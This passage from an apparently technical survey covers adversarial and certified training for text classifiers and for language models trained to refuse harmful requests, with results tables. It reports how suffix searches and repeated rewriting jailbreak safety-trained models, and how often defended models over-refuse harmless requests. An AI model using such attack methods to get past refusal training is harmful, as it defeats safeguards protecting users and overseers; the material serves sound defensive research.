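Adversarial training can use any of these searches for its inner maximisation, but they require a lot of computation. For a text of 100 words with eight alternatives each, greedy search for five swaps needs 3,920 runs of the classifier. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three runs, so a search at every step would make training more than a thousand times slower. Using gradient estimates to pick ten candidates for each swap, and testing only those, would reduce the search to the equivalent of about 65 runs.

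Searching less often takes even less computation. Lei and colleagues searched only once, for altered versions of a fifth of the training texts, then added these with their correct labels and retrained the classifier. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, before and after retraining.

| Texts | Network | Unaltered texts | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake and real news | LSTM | 93.3 → 94.5 | 16.5 → 32.7 |
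| Fake and real news | Convolutional | 93.1 → 93.8 | 35.4 → 40.0 |
| Spam | LSTM | 99.7 → 99.5 | 31.1 → 50.1 |
| Spam | Convolutional | 99.1 → 99.2 | 48.6 → 54.2 |
| Reviews | LSTM | 96.4 → 97.3 | 30.0 → 46.7 |
| Reviews | Convolutional | 93.6 → 94.9 | 23.1 → 44.4 |

Retraining helped in all six cases and barely reduced ordinary accuracy, but the best classifier still failed on nearly half the attacked texts. One likely reason is that the altered texts were the worst versions for the old parameters. Once retraining changes the parameters, other versions become the worst, and the classifier is never trained on them. Solving the min-max problem requires a new search after each change.

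Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, did search again at every step. Their classifier labels Windows programs as harmless or malicious. Its input is a list of 22,761 zeros and ones, each recording whether the program refers to a particular system function. An attacker may add references but not remove any, because removal could break the program, so a file with $r$ references has $2^{22761-r}$ allowed versions.

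Before each update, the training program ran a 50-step search for every malicious file in the batch. It did not alter the harmless files, since their developers have no reason to want them flagged. Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four searches. Two moved through values between 0 and 1, as PGD does, and rounded the result at the end, one at a fixed threshold and the other at random thresholds. The other two switched entries from 0 to 1, one several at a time and the other singly.

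They then attacked each classifier with all four searches and a fifth from earlier research. The table gives the percentage of malicious test files that each classifier labelled harmless. The last column gives the estimated number of different malicious examples the classifier saw in training, as a multiple of the number in ordinary training.

| Search used in training | Same search | Worst of the other searches | Examples seen |
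|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7 | 1.0 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 99.2 | 2.6 |
| Random rounding | 5.9 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Several entries at a time | 7.6 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| One entry at a time | 7.9 | 99.5 | 1.0 |

Every trained classifier looked robust against the search it had trained on, but another search defeated two of them almost completely. The same thing happened to the image classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against single gradient steps. Random rounding worked best, which Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of examples it produced. The ranking in the table fits that explanation, but it covers only four searches. Random rounding also raised the share of harmless programs flagged as malicious from 8.2% to 11.8%.

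Later tests were less favourable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) applied a stronger search to Android malware detectors, including one trained with random rounding. That detector resisted small numbers of changes better than an undefended network, but 99.45% of attacks succeeded when the number of changes was unlimited. The new search also reduced the accuracy of the most robust detector in the comparison to about 5%, from more than 83% against 15 earlier attacks.

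## Can training on word embeddings stand in for training on words?

Searching for the worst wording of every training text makes training many times slower. Using embeddings avoids this search, because the loss has a gradient with respect to them. A training program can keep the words fixed, move their vectors a short way in a direction that raises the loss, and train the classifier on the moved vectors. This is PGD as used for images, and each step takes about as much computation as one ordinary training step, however many wordings the text has. But the moved vectors almost never correspond to a text, so it is unclear how well the training protects against real changes of wording.

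### From a regulariser to PGD

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced the method with a single gradient step. If $g$ is the gradient of the correct label's log-probability with respect to all the embeddings in the text, the perturbation is

$$r = -\varepsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

The perturbation has length $\varepsilon$ and points in the direction that lowers the correct label's probability fastest. Miyato and colleagues intended it as a regulariser, a change to training that improves accuracy on ordinary new texts. They did not intend it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. On film reviews, a variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random perturbations helped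 less, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and barely changes the loss.

If $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the classifier could learn embedding vectors so long that a shift of $\varepsilon$ no longer matters. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single step with several steps of PGD. It computes the gradient for the classifier's parameters at every step and updates the parameters with the average, so the classifier also learns from the intermediate points. The aim was again to improve ordinary accuracy, and the average score of BERT-base, a widely used language network, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 on a standard set of language tasks.

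Zhu and colleagues nevertheless call their embedding attacker "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no text edit can produce. If it were strictly stronger, a classifier that withstood every embedding attack would also withstand every text attack.

### When does a region of embeddings cover the words?

The claim fails if the radius is small. Suppose the nearest permitted substitute for "free" is "complimentary", whose vector lies at distance 1.0, and training allows perturbations of up to 0.05. The ball around "free" then contains no other permitted word. Neither attacker is stronger than the other, because the text attacker can reach "complimentary", which the embedding attacker can't, and the embedding attacker can reach points that no text produces.

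On the toy spam filter, "Free cash" scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.5. Suppose a network gives real words the same scores but takes embeddings as input, with "free" at 0 and "complimentary" at 1.0 on a line. The word's contribution stays at 1.2 from position 0 to position 0.5, then falls steadily to 0.3 at position 1.0. The message therefore still scores 0.5 anywhere within 0.05 of "free", and a certificate for that ball would be valid. But "complimentary" is outside the ball, and "Complimentary cash" scores 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.4, so it passes the filter.

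Robustness at a small radius could protect against the swap if it held along the whole line from "free" to "complimentary". That line is 20 steps of 0.05 long, so if each step lowered the score by less than 0.025, the whole swap would lower it by less than 0.5 and the filter would still flag the message. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it searches only within a small radius of the training texts, and most of the line lies outside that radius.

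A larger region can give a guarantee about words. Let $\mathcal{V}(x)$ be a region of embedding space that contains the vectors of every text in the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, and let $\overline{R}$ be a proved over-estimate of the largest loss in that region. Then

$$\max_{z \in \mathcal{U}(x)} L(\theta,z,y) \;\leq\; \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}(x)} L(\theta,v,y) \;\leq\; \overline{R}.$$

If $\overline{R}$ is below 0.693, no permitted wording changes a two-class filter's decision. The first inequality holds whenever the region contains the words, even though most of the region's points correspond to no text. Those extra points may, however, make the bound too loose to be useful.

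PGD inside the same region doesn't prove robustness, because it underestimates the region's maximum. It is even less informative for word embeddings than for images. On the line from "free" to "complimentary", a search that starts at "free" finds a gradient of zero and stops, so it misses a swap that works. On another network, the score might dip only at position 0.6 on the line, where there is no word, and the search would find a failure that no sender can exploit. Accuracy under an embedding attack can therefore be higher or lower than robust accuracy for words.

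### Balls, boxes and convex hulls

Enlarging the ball until it contains every substitute may also bring in words with the opposite meaning. Miyato and colleagues found that after ordinary training "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". A ball around "good" wide enough for all its synonyms may therefore include "bad", and then no classifier of film reviews can be both accurate and robust across the ball.

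Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, argue that the region should contain every substitute, be as small as possible and be convex, so that gradient steps can move around in it. The smallest such region is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the substitutes' vectors:

$$\hat v_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

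Here $s_{ij}$ is the $j$th word allowed at position $i$, including the original. A two-dimensional example shows what the shape changes. The original word is at (0, 0), two substitutes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score falls by the sum of the coordinates. Swapping in either substitute therefore lowers the score by 1.

| Region | Largest drop in the region | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 1.00 | At either substitute |
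| Ball of radius 1 | 1.41 | At (0.71, 0.71) |
| Smallest box | 2.00 | At (1, 1) |

With a margin of 1.2, an exact calculation on the hull proves the message safe, but the ball and the box both contain points that get past the filter. When the score is linear, some real word always scores as badly as the worst point in the hull, so checking the hull gives the same result as checking the words. In a deep network, the worst point may lie between words.

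The hull grows along with the embeddings, so the model can't weaken the attack by enlarging them, a loophole that Miyato and colleagues had to close. The gradient also reaches the vector of every substitute with a positive weight, so training can bring synonyms closer together. An otherwise ordinary LSTM using Dong and colleagues' trained vectors had 73.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.9% for an undefended one.

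Their program searches for a bad point in the hull by adjusting the weights $w_{ij}$ with gradient steps. A penalty on spreading the weight over several words pushes the point towards a real substitute. In one test, accuracy under an attack was 61.6% without this penalty and 75.7% with a moderate one. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) instead draws points from the hull at random, with a setting that controls how close they fall to a single word.

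Dong and colleagues compared the three regions on film reviews. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, under one word-substitution attack.

| Region used in training | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Ball | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| Box | 64.7 | 75.0 |
| Convex hull | 79.0 | 78.2 |

The box and hull methods differ in their guarantees as well as their shapes. The box results come from Jia and colleagues' robust training, which carries interval bounds through the network and let them certify 74.2% of reviews for a convolutional network. The hull's 78.2% is only accuracy under attack, so its three extra points come without a proof of robustness.

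### Robustness that recalibration removes

Most of the robustness that a text classifier seemed to gain from the corrected Danskin direction came from overconfidence. Raina and colleagues show that training on embeddings can also make a classifier overconfident, so that it appears more robust than it is.

A classifier turns its scores $l_c$ into probabilities with the formula

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

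The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a higher one moves them closer together. The temperature never changes a decision, but many attack programs choose each swap by how much it lowers the correct label's probability, which depends on $T$.

On the toy filter, "Win free cash now" has a margin of 1.7, which gives "spam" a probability of 84.6%. Replacing "free" lowers this to 69.0%, while replacing "now" lowers it only to 83.2%, so a search can use the probabilities to choose which word to attack first. At $T = 0.01$ the three margins become 170, 80 and 160. At ordinary computer precision, all three probabilities round to exactly 1, so the search can no longer use them to rank the words. Extreme underconfidence also makes the words hard to rank, because all the probabilities are then almost equal.

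An attacker can undo this by recalibrating a copy of the classifier. They choose the temperature that best fits the copy's probabilities to a set of labelled texts, search for adversarial examples on the copy, and send them to the original. The original misclassifies every text that the copy misclassifies, because the two always assign the same label.

Raina and colleagues tested this on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews, with the transformer DeBERTa. Each classifier in the table labelled 88% to 89% of the unaltered reviews correctly. The other columns give accuracy, in per cent, under one word-substitution attack.

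| Training | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | – |
| Ordinary, with scores multiplied by a large constant | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, with rescaled gradients | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| Corrected Danskin direction | 56.5 | 18.4 |
| PGD on embeddings, with rescaled gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 |

PGD training seemed to triple the classifier's robustness, but recalibration removed the whole gain. The apparent gain again came from rescaling the gradients, which had the same effect without adversarial examples. PGD training without this rescaling scored 19.9%, only two points above the baseline. It gained about six points each against another word-substitution attack and an attack that changes characters.

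After simple recalibration, an underconfident classifier still scored 21.9%, but choosing the temperature that made the attack most successful lowered its score to the baseline's 17.8%. Training on convex hulls did not help much on this network either. The resulting classifier scored 15.1% under the attack in the table, below the baseline. One likely reason is that the attack was not limited to the substitute lists used in training.

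Raina and colleagues found a gain that remained after recalibration. They trained with a temperature of $T = 200$, which pulls the probabilities together, so the network reaches a low loss only if its scores are much further apart. After recalibration, the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 17.7% to 24.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by about one point. Ordinary training with the same high temperature and rescaled gradients reached 26.8% and did at least as well as the PGD version under all four attacks, so perturbing the embeddings added no measurable benefit beyond the effect of temperature.

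This illusion does not affect certificates, because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the sign of the margin. A proof that the margin is positive therefore remains valid.

### Training a language model to refuse

Developers can also train a language model itself to refuse harmful requests, without a separate filter. An earlier method, R2D2, searched for strings to append to each request, which took a great deal of computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the embeddings of the request instead.

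Each training example contains a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". If $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings, CAT solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(h \mid e(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(y \mid e(x)+\delta^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

$$\text{where}\quad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \leq \varepsilon} \log p_\theta(h \mid e(x)+\delta).$$

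Minimizing the first average makes the harmful reply less likely and the refusal more likely on the perturbed request. The second average uses ordinary requests $x'$ and good replies $y'$, because otherwise the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's and needs no ordinary conversations.

This resembles the min-max problem but lacks its guarantee. The attacker maximises the probability of $h$, while the defender's loss also includes the refusal, so $\delta^*$ need not maximise the defender's loss. A small loss also limits the probability of only one harmful reply, and a language model can word a harmful reply in many ways. This loss has no equivalent of the 0.693 threshold, below which a classifier's decision must be correct.

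The perturbations are also small. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to between 0.05 and 0.1 of the average embedding length. At 0.05, two embeddings of average length are within $\varepsilon$ of each other only if the angle between them is less than 3 degrees. The region around a token's embedding therefore contains no other token unless the model gives the two almost identical embeddings.

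Training on word embeddings nevertheless helps against attacks that use real text. Xhonneux and colleagues used it to train models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and reported large gains against attacks that append or rewrite text. R2D2's full training took 299 times as much computation as theirs.

*MixAT* (2025) reran several methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model, and counted how often seven attacks obtained harmful replies. It also tested latent adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors in a model's hidden layers. The MixAT method first rewrites the request with a set of persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version, so its region is a collection of small balls around real paraphrases. The first three columns of the table give attack success rates in per cent, and the last gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

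| Training | Suffix search | Repeated rewriting | At least one of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R2D2 (real suffixes) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 30.0 |
| CAT | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 95.0 |
| Latent, first variant | 45.0 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Latent, second variant | 20.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 97.5 |
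| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 97.5 |

CAT reduced the suffix search's success rate from 85.0% to 12.5%, although its region probably contains none of those suffixes. It did much less against rewriting. On another model, Llama3-8B, repeated rewriting succeeded on 67.5% of requests before CAT and 70.0% after. The second latent variant looks better than CAT in the third column, but it badly damaged the model, cutting its accuracy on easy science questions from 81.0% to 31.7%.

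Training on paraphrases alone or on embeddings alone left most requests open to at least one attack, while MixAT left 15% open. Most of this improvement comes from using both kinds of training, since a version that alternated between them without perturbing the paraphrases left 22.5% open. The test used only 40 requests, so the difference between 22.5% and 15% is three requests. An attack that succeeded on none of the 40 could still have a true success rate of up to 7.2%, at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for certified texts.

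### Giving hard requests more weight

All these methods average the loss over the training requests, so a few requests that remain easy to attack can disappear in a good average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which gives such requests more weight. It lets the weights differ from equal ones by at most $\eta$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and minimises the largest weighted loss, less a small penalty for unequal weights. The dual of that problem is

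$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0}\Big\{\lambda\eta + (\lambda+\kappa)\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\},$$

where $L$ is the loss on a perturbed request and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. Each request receives a weight proportional to $e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. For two requests with losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight if $\lambda+\kappa = 1$ and 55% if it is 10.

Adding WARDEN to CAT lowered the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 5.6%, and adding it to CAPO lowered the rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr-7B, adding it to CAPO lowered the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered also fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so part of that gain may come from the model refusing more requests in general. Adding it to MixAT on Zephyr-7B lowered the rate from 1.25% to zero, and the model still answered every harmless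 request.

That zero is an average over four attacks, again on 40 requests, and excludes the rewriting searches that worked best against CAT. The Wasserstein formula in the section on new messages allows for an attacker who moves a message to a new wording, but WARDEN only shifts weight among the requests it already has, so it can't cover anything missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this reweighting gives no guarantee against substantially different attacks.

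### What a theorem about linear transformers explains

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) uses a much simpler system to study why training on small shifts of embeddings should protect against new tokens that lie outside the region of those shifts. The prompt contains $N$ worked examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a linear rule $y = w \cdot x$, followed by a new $x$, and a one-layer linear transformer has to predict the new $y$. In training, the attacker may move the embedding of each example by up to $\varepsilon$. In testing, the attacker instead moves the last $M$ inputs themselves by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for an adversarial suffix.

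Fu and Wang replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. If the embedding has no more dimensions than the input, the average squared error under the suffix attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For fixed singular values, a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the first term smaller. This links embedding perturbations in training to input perturbations in testing, even if neither region contains the other.

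The improvement is less encouraging because it comes from shrinking the model's predictions toward zero. In one dimension, with inputs of variance 1, many examples and an embedding that leaves inputs unchanged, the trained model's prediction is the correct answer multiplied by $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it predicts half the correct value, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ about 1% of it. The suffix's influence shrinks by the same factor. In the limit of large $\varepsilon$, the model predicts zero whatever the prompt contains, so no suffix can affect it. The resulting error is part of the constant term that a larger $\varepsilon$ never removes.

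The bound may hardly change at the radii used in practice. If the smallest singular value is 1, setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ reduces the first term by less than 0.001%. Halving that term requires $\varepsilon$ to equal the smallest singular value.

The singular values can also change during training, because the embedding matrix is learned. Multiplying both the matrix and $\varepsilon$ by ten leaves the first term unchanged. In Fu and Wang's solution, a model with a larger embedding matrix and correspondingly smaller attention weights makes the same predictions on unaltered prompts but is less affected by a shift of $\varepsilon$. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings, but the theorem does not rule it out.

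The theorem's setting partly resembles a real model. A token can be written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which the embedding matrix multiplies. Such vectors have one entry for every token in the vocabulary, usually far more than an embedding has, so the condition on dimensions holds. Any two of them are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so an attacker with $\rho = \sqrt{2}$ could replace every token in the suffix. But the theorem assumes linear attention and normally distributed inputs, which these vectors are not. It bounds the average error of a predicted number and has no equivalent of a decision to refuse. It therefore suggests why a language model might become less sensitive to a suffix, but doesn't bound how often a suffix succeeds.

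Fu and Wang also used the bound to predict that embedding matrices with neither very large nor very small singular values would make models more robust. Their method, ER-CAT, adds the spread of the singular values to CAT's loss as a penalty. The table compares CAT and ER-CAT, with results in per cent. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests on which a judge model prefers the trained model's reply to an older model's, adjusted for length.

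| Model | Suffix search succeeds, CAT → ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT → ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 36.7 → 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 15.8 → 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 67.5 → 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 45.7 → 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 77.1 → 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 → 16.0 | 41.8 → 40.4 |

No model improved in both columns. Fu and Wang see a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness, which is fair for Vicuna and Llama-2. But when they added the penalty, they also reduced the weight on the safety part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, and that change alone could make a model more useful and easier to attack. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect. As they raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna, the suffix search's success rate went from 13.8% to 12.0%, up to 30.0% and back to 16.2%. They attribute this to the optimiser,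 which rescales gradients and may cancel much of the change, but the inconsistent results leave little evidence that the singular values make these models robust.

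## How can a classifier be trained so that its robustness is proved?

Methods that train on shifted embeddings search for points with high loss, and the search may miss worse ones. Certified training instead calculates an upper bound on the robust loss for each training text, then adjusts the parameters to lower that bound. The bound is the over-estimate $\overline{R}$ from the section on the min-max problem, and a value below 0.693 certifies a two-label filter's decision.

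The calculation must be fast, because training repeats it many times for every text. It must also have a gradient with respect to the parameters, and it must not overestimate the loss by too much. Interval bound propagation (IBP), which researchers had already used on image classifiers, easily meets the first two requirements, but the third is harder to meet.

### Carrying intervals through a network

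IBP replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains its value for every allowed version of the text. Jia and colleagues start with the embeddings. At each position, they record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the vectors of all the allowed words. These values define the smallest box around the vectors with sides parallel to the axes, so two numbers per coordinate are enough to cover all $10^{31}$ versions of a film review.

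Each layer then turns the intervals for its inputs into intervals for its outputs. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights $a_j$ and adds a constant $b$. If input $j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the largest possible output is

$$u = b + \sum_{a_j>0} a_j u_j + \sum_{a_j<0} a_j l_j.$$

Exchanging $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the smallest output. For example, with weights 2 and −3, no constant, and inputs in [0, 1] and [−1, 1], the output lies in [−3, 5].

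Most activation functions never decrease, so IBP only has to apply them to the two ends of the interval. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns [−3, 5] into [0, 5].

Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that are common in language networks. One is multiplying two computed values, as LSTMs do. The smallest and largest possible products always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the program multiplies each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four results. For [−1, 2] times [3, 4], these are −4 and 8.

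Attention layers use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weight of word $c$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and every other score is as low as possible:

$$u_c^{\text{weight}} = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c}+\sum_{j\neq c} e^{l_j}}.$$

The last layer gives an interval for each label's score. The lowest possible score of the correct label minus the highest possible score of any other label is a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, it is a certificate of robustness.

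The toy spam filter has only one linear layer, so IBP gives its exact worst-case score, which is 0.7 for "Win cash now, win free cash".

With more layers, the intervals can become too wide. Suppose a network computes ReLU($z$) + ReLU(−$z$) for $z$ in [−1, 1]. The sum equals $|z|$, so its true range is [0, 1]. IBP bounds each term separately, giving each the range [0, 1] and the sum the range [0, 2], but a sum of 2 would require $z$ to be 1 and −1 at once. If a filter's margin were 1.5 minus this sum, the margin could never fall below 0.5, but IBP would give a lower bound of −0.5 and return no certificate.

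### Training until the bound is tight

How loose the bound is depends on the parameters, so training can tighten it. In the example, setting the weight of one ReLU term to zero would make the interval exact. Jia and colleagues train on a weighted combination of the ordinary loss $L$ and the upper bound,

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,\overline{R},$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. They begin with a small box and widen it gradually. If $v$ is a coordinate of the original word's vector and the full interval is $[l, u]$, the program uses

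$$[\,v - \epsilon(v-l),\; v+\epsilon(u-v)\,]$$

and raises $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. It raises $\kappa$ over the same period, then continues training with the full box. Starting with the full box reduced the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 percentage points, but keeping $\kappa$ fixed did no harm. The certificates are valid whatever the schedule, because the program computes them afterwards with $\epsilon = 1$.

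The choice of word vectors mattered more. A box fits badly around vectors that lie along a diagonal, so Jia and colleagues passed the standard vectors through an extra trained layer before drawing the boxes. Without that step, no convolutional network they trained got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

This is how the convolutional network reached the 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy given earlier. An LSTM reached 64.7% under attack and 63.0% certified.

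The main drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered reviews, which fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network. The certified network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and adding layers or making them wider did not help. This is underfitting, the opposite of robust overfitting. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help.

Certified training also made the remaining failures easier to anticipate, because they usually occurred on reviews that the network had classified with low confidence before the attack. The certified network had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of its failures, compared with 92% of the ordinary network's failures.

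Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. The program computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

### When only a few symbols may change

The box allows the attacker to change every word at once. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used a different region because their attacker may change at most $\delta$ words or characters.

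One paper's method takes every text that differs from the original by one substitution and moves its embeddings $\delta$ times as far from those of the original. The convex hull of these points and the original, called a simplex in the paper, contains the embeddings of every text with up to $\delta$ substitutions. The first layer's largest and smallest values over this hull occur at its corners, so the method evaluates that layer at each corner and uses ordinary intervals in later layers.

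The swaps in "Win free cash now" lower the toy filter's score by 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares the largest true drop with the drops that the simplex and the box allow.

| Swaps allowed | True largest drop | Simplex | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The message has a margin of 1.7, so the simplex bound certifies it against one swap, but the box bound does not. Neither bound certifies it against two swaps, although the message is robust. From three swaps on, the box bound is tighter because the simplex allows the most damaging swap to count three times. A program could compute both bounds and use the better one.

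Huang and colleagues tested classifiers on sentences from film reviews with up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Each sentence had at most 1,436,026 versions, few enough to check them all, so they could measure the true robust accuracy. The results are in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Every version checked |
|---|---|---|---|
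| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typing errors added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The adversarially trained network looked slightly more robust than the certified one under attack, but its true robust accuracy was 47 points lower. The attack missed many versions of the text that fooled the network. In one of the paper's examples, it missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative prediction positive.

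Certified training had a much smaller advantage when there were fewer versions to search. For synonym swaps, with at most 5,136 versions per sentence, the true robust accuracy was 74.6% after adversarial training and 76.5% after certified training. For up to two typing errors in news stories, the figures were 81.6% and 87.1%.

IBP could certify few examples for networks trained in other ways. Word vectors that keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart increased the share it could certify by up to 33.2%, because closer synonyms make the simplex smaller.

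### Certificates for edit distance

Boxes and simplices both compare texts position by position, so they don't cover insertions and deletions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduced LipsLev, which covers both by bounding how much the margin can change per edit. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. If $m(x)$ is the margin on text $x$ and $K$ is the constant, then for every text $z$,

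$$|m(x) - m(z)| \leq K\,\mathrm{lev}(x,z).$$

The margin therefore stays positive whenever $\mathrm{lev}(x,z) < m(x)/K$, and $m(x)/K$ is the certified radius. $K$ depends only on the network, so certifying a new text takes one run of the classifier to find its margin and one division.

On the toy filter, the most damaging single edit deletes the space between two listed words, which joins them into one unknown word. Joining "free" to another "free" lowers the score by 2.4, and no single edit to any text can change the score by more, so $K = 2.4$. "Win cash now, win free cash" has a margin of 3.5, which gives a certified radius of 3.5/2.4 = 1.46. The filter therefore flags the message after any single edit. Checking every such edit directly would take up to 5,198 runs with a 95-character alphabet. The certificate cannot extend to two edits, because deleting two spaces gives "Wincash now, winfree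 cash", which scores −0.5.

The layers of a neural network output vectors, so tracking the effect of a text edit through them requires a distance between sequences of vectors. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the one LipsLev uses, which extends edit distance so that replacing a vector with a similar one adds little to the distance. Each layer has its own Lipschitz constant under this distance, and the product of these constants is a valid constant for the network. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps the product at or below 1. It does this during training so that the parameters can adapt to the division.

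Guarantees against character edits are much weaker than those against word swaps. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, a one-layer character-level convolutional network had 74.80% accuracy on unaltered texts from AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. Its certified accuracy was 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two.

Huang and colleagues' figure of 87.1% for two typing errors also comes from AG-News, but their attacker is far weaker. It can replace each character with only one other and cannot insert or delete characters, so a text has at most 722 versions with a single error. When any single insertion, deletion or replacement is allowed, again with an alphabet of 95 characters, a text of 722 characters has about 137,000 such versions.

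LipsLev's bound is also loose because it multiplies the layers' constants together. The product combines the worst case of every layer, but the edit that most affects the first layer may barely affect the second.

### Bounding slopes and curvature

IBP needs the list of substitutes during training. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, object that real attackers don't have to keep to a list. They limit the network's slopes instead. Let $M_j$ be a bound on the absolute slope of a score $F$ with respect to input coordinate $j$, valid for every input. If a change of wording shifts the coordinates by $\delta_j$, then

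$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \leq \sum_j M_j|\delta_j|.$$

Training adds the sum of all the $M_j$ to the ordinary loss, which requires no list. Certifying a particular text still requires a list or a distance limit to determine how large the shifts can be.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise curvature, the rate at which the slopes change. With $T_{jk}$ as a bound on the second derivatives, their inequality is

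$$|F(x+\delta) - F(x)| \leq \sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

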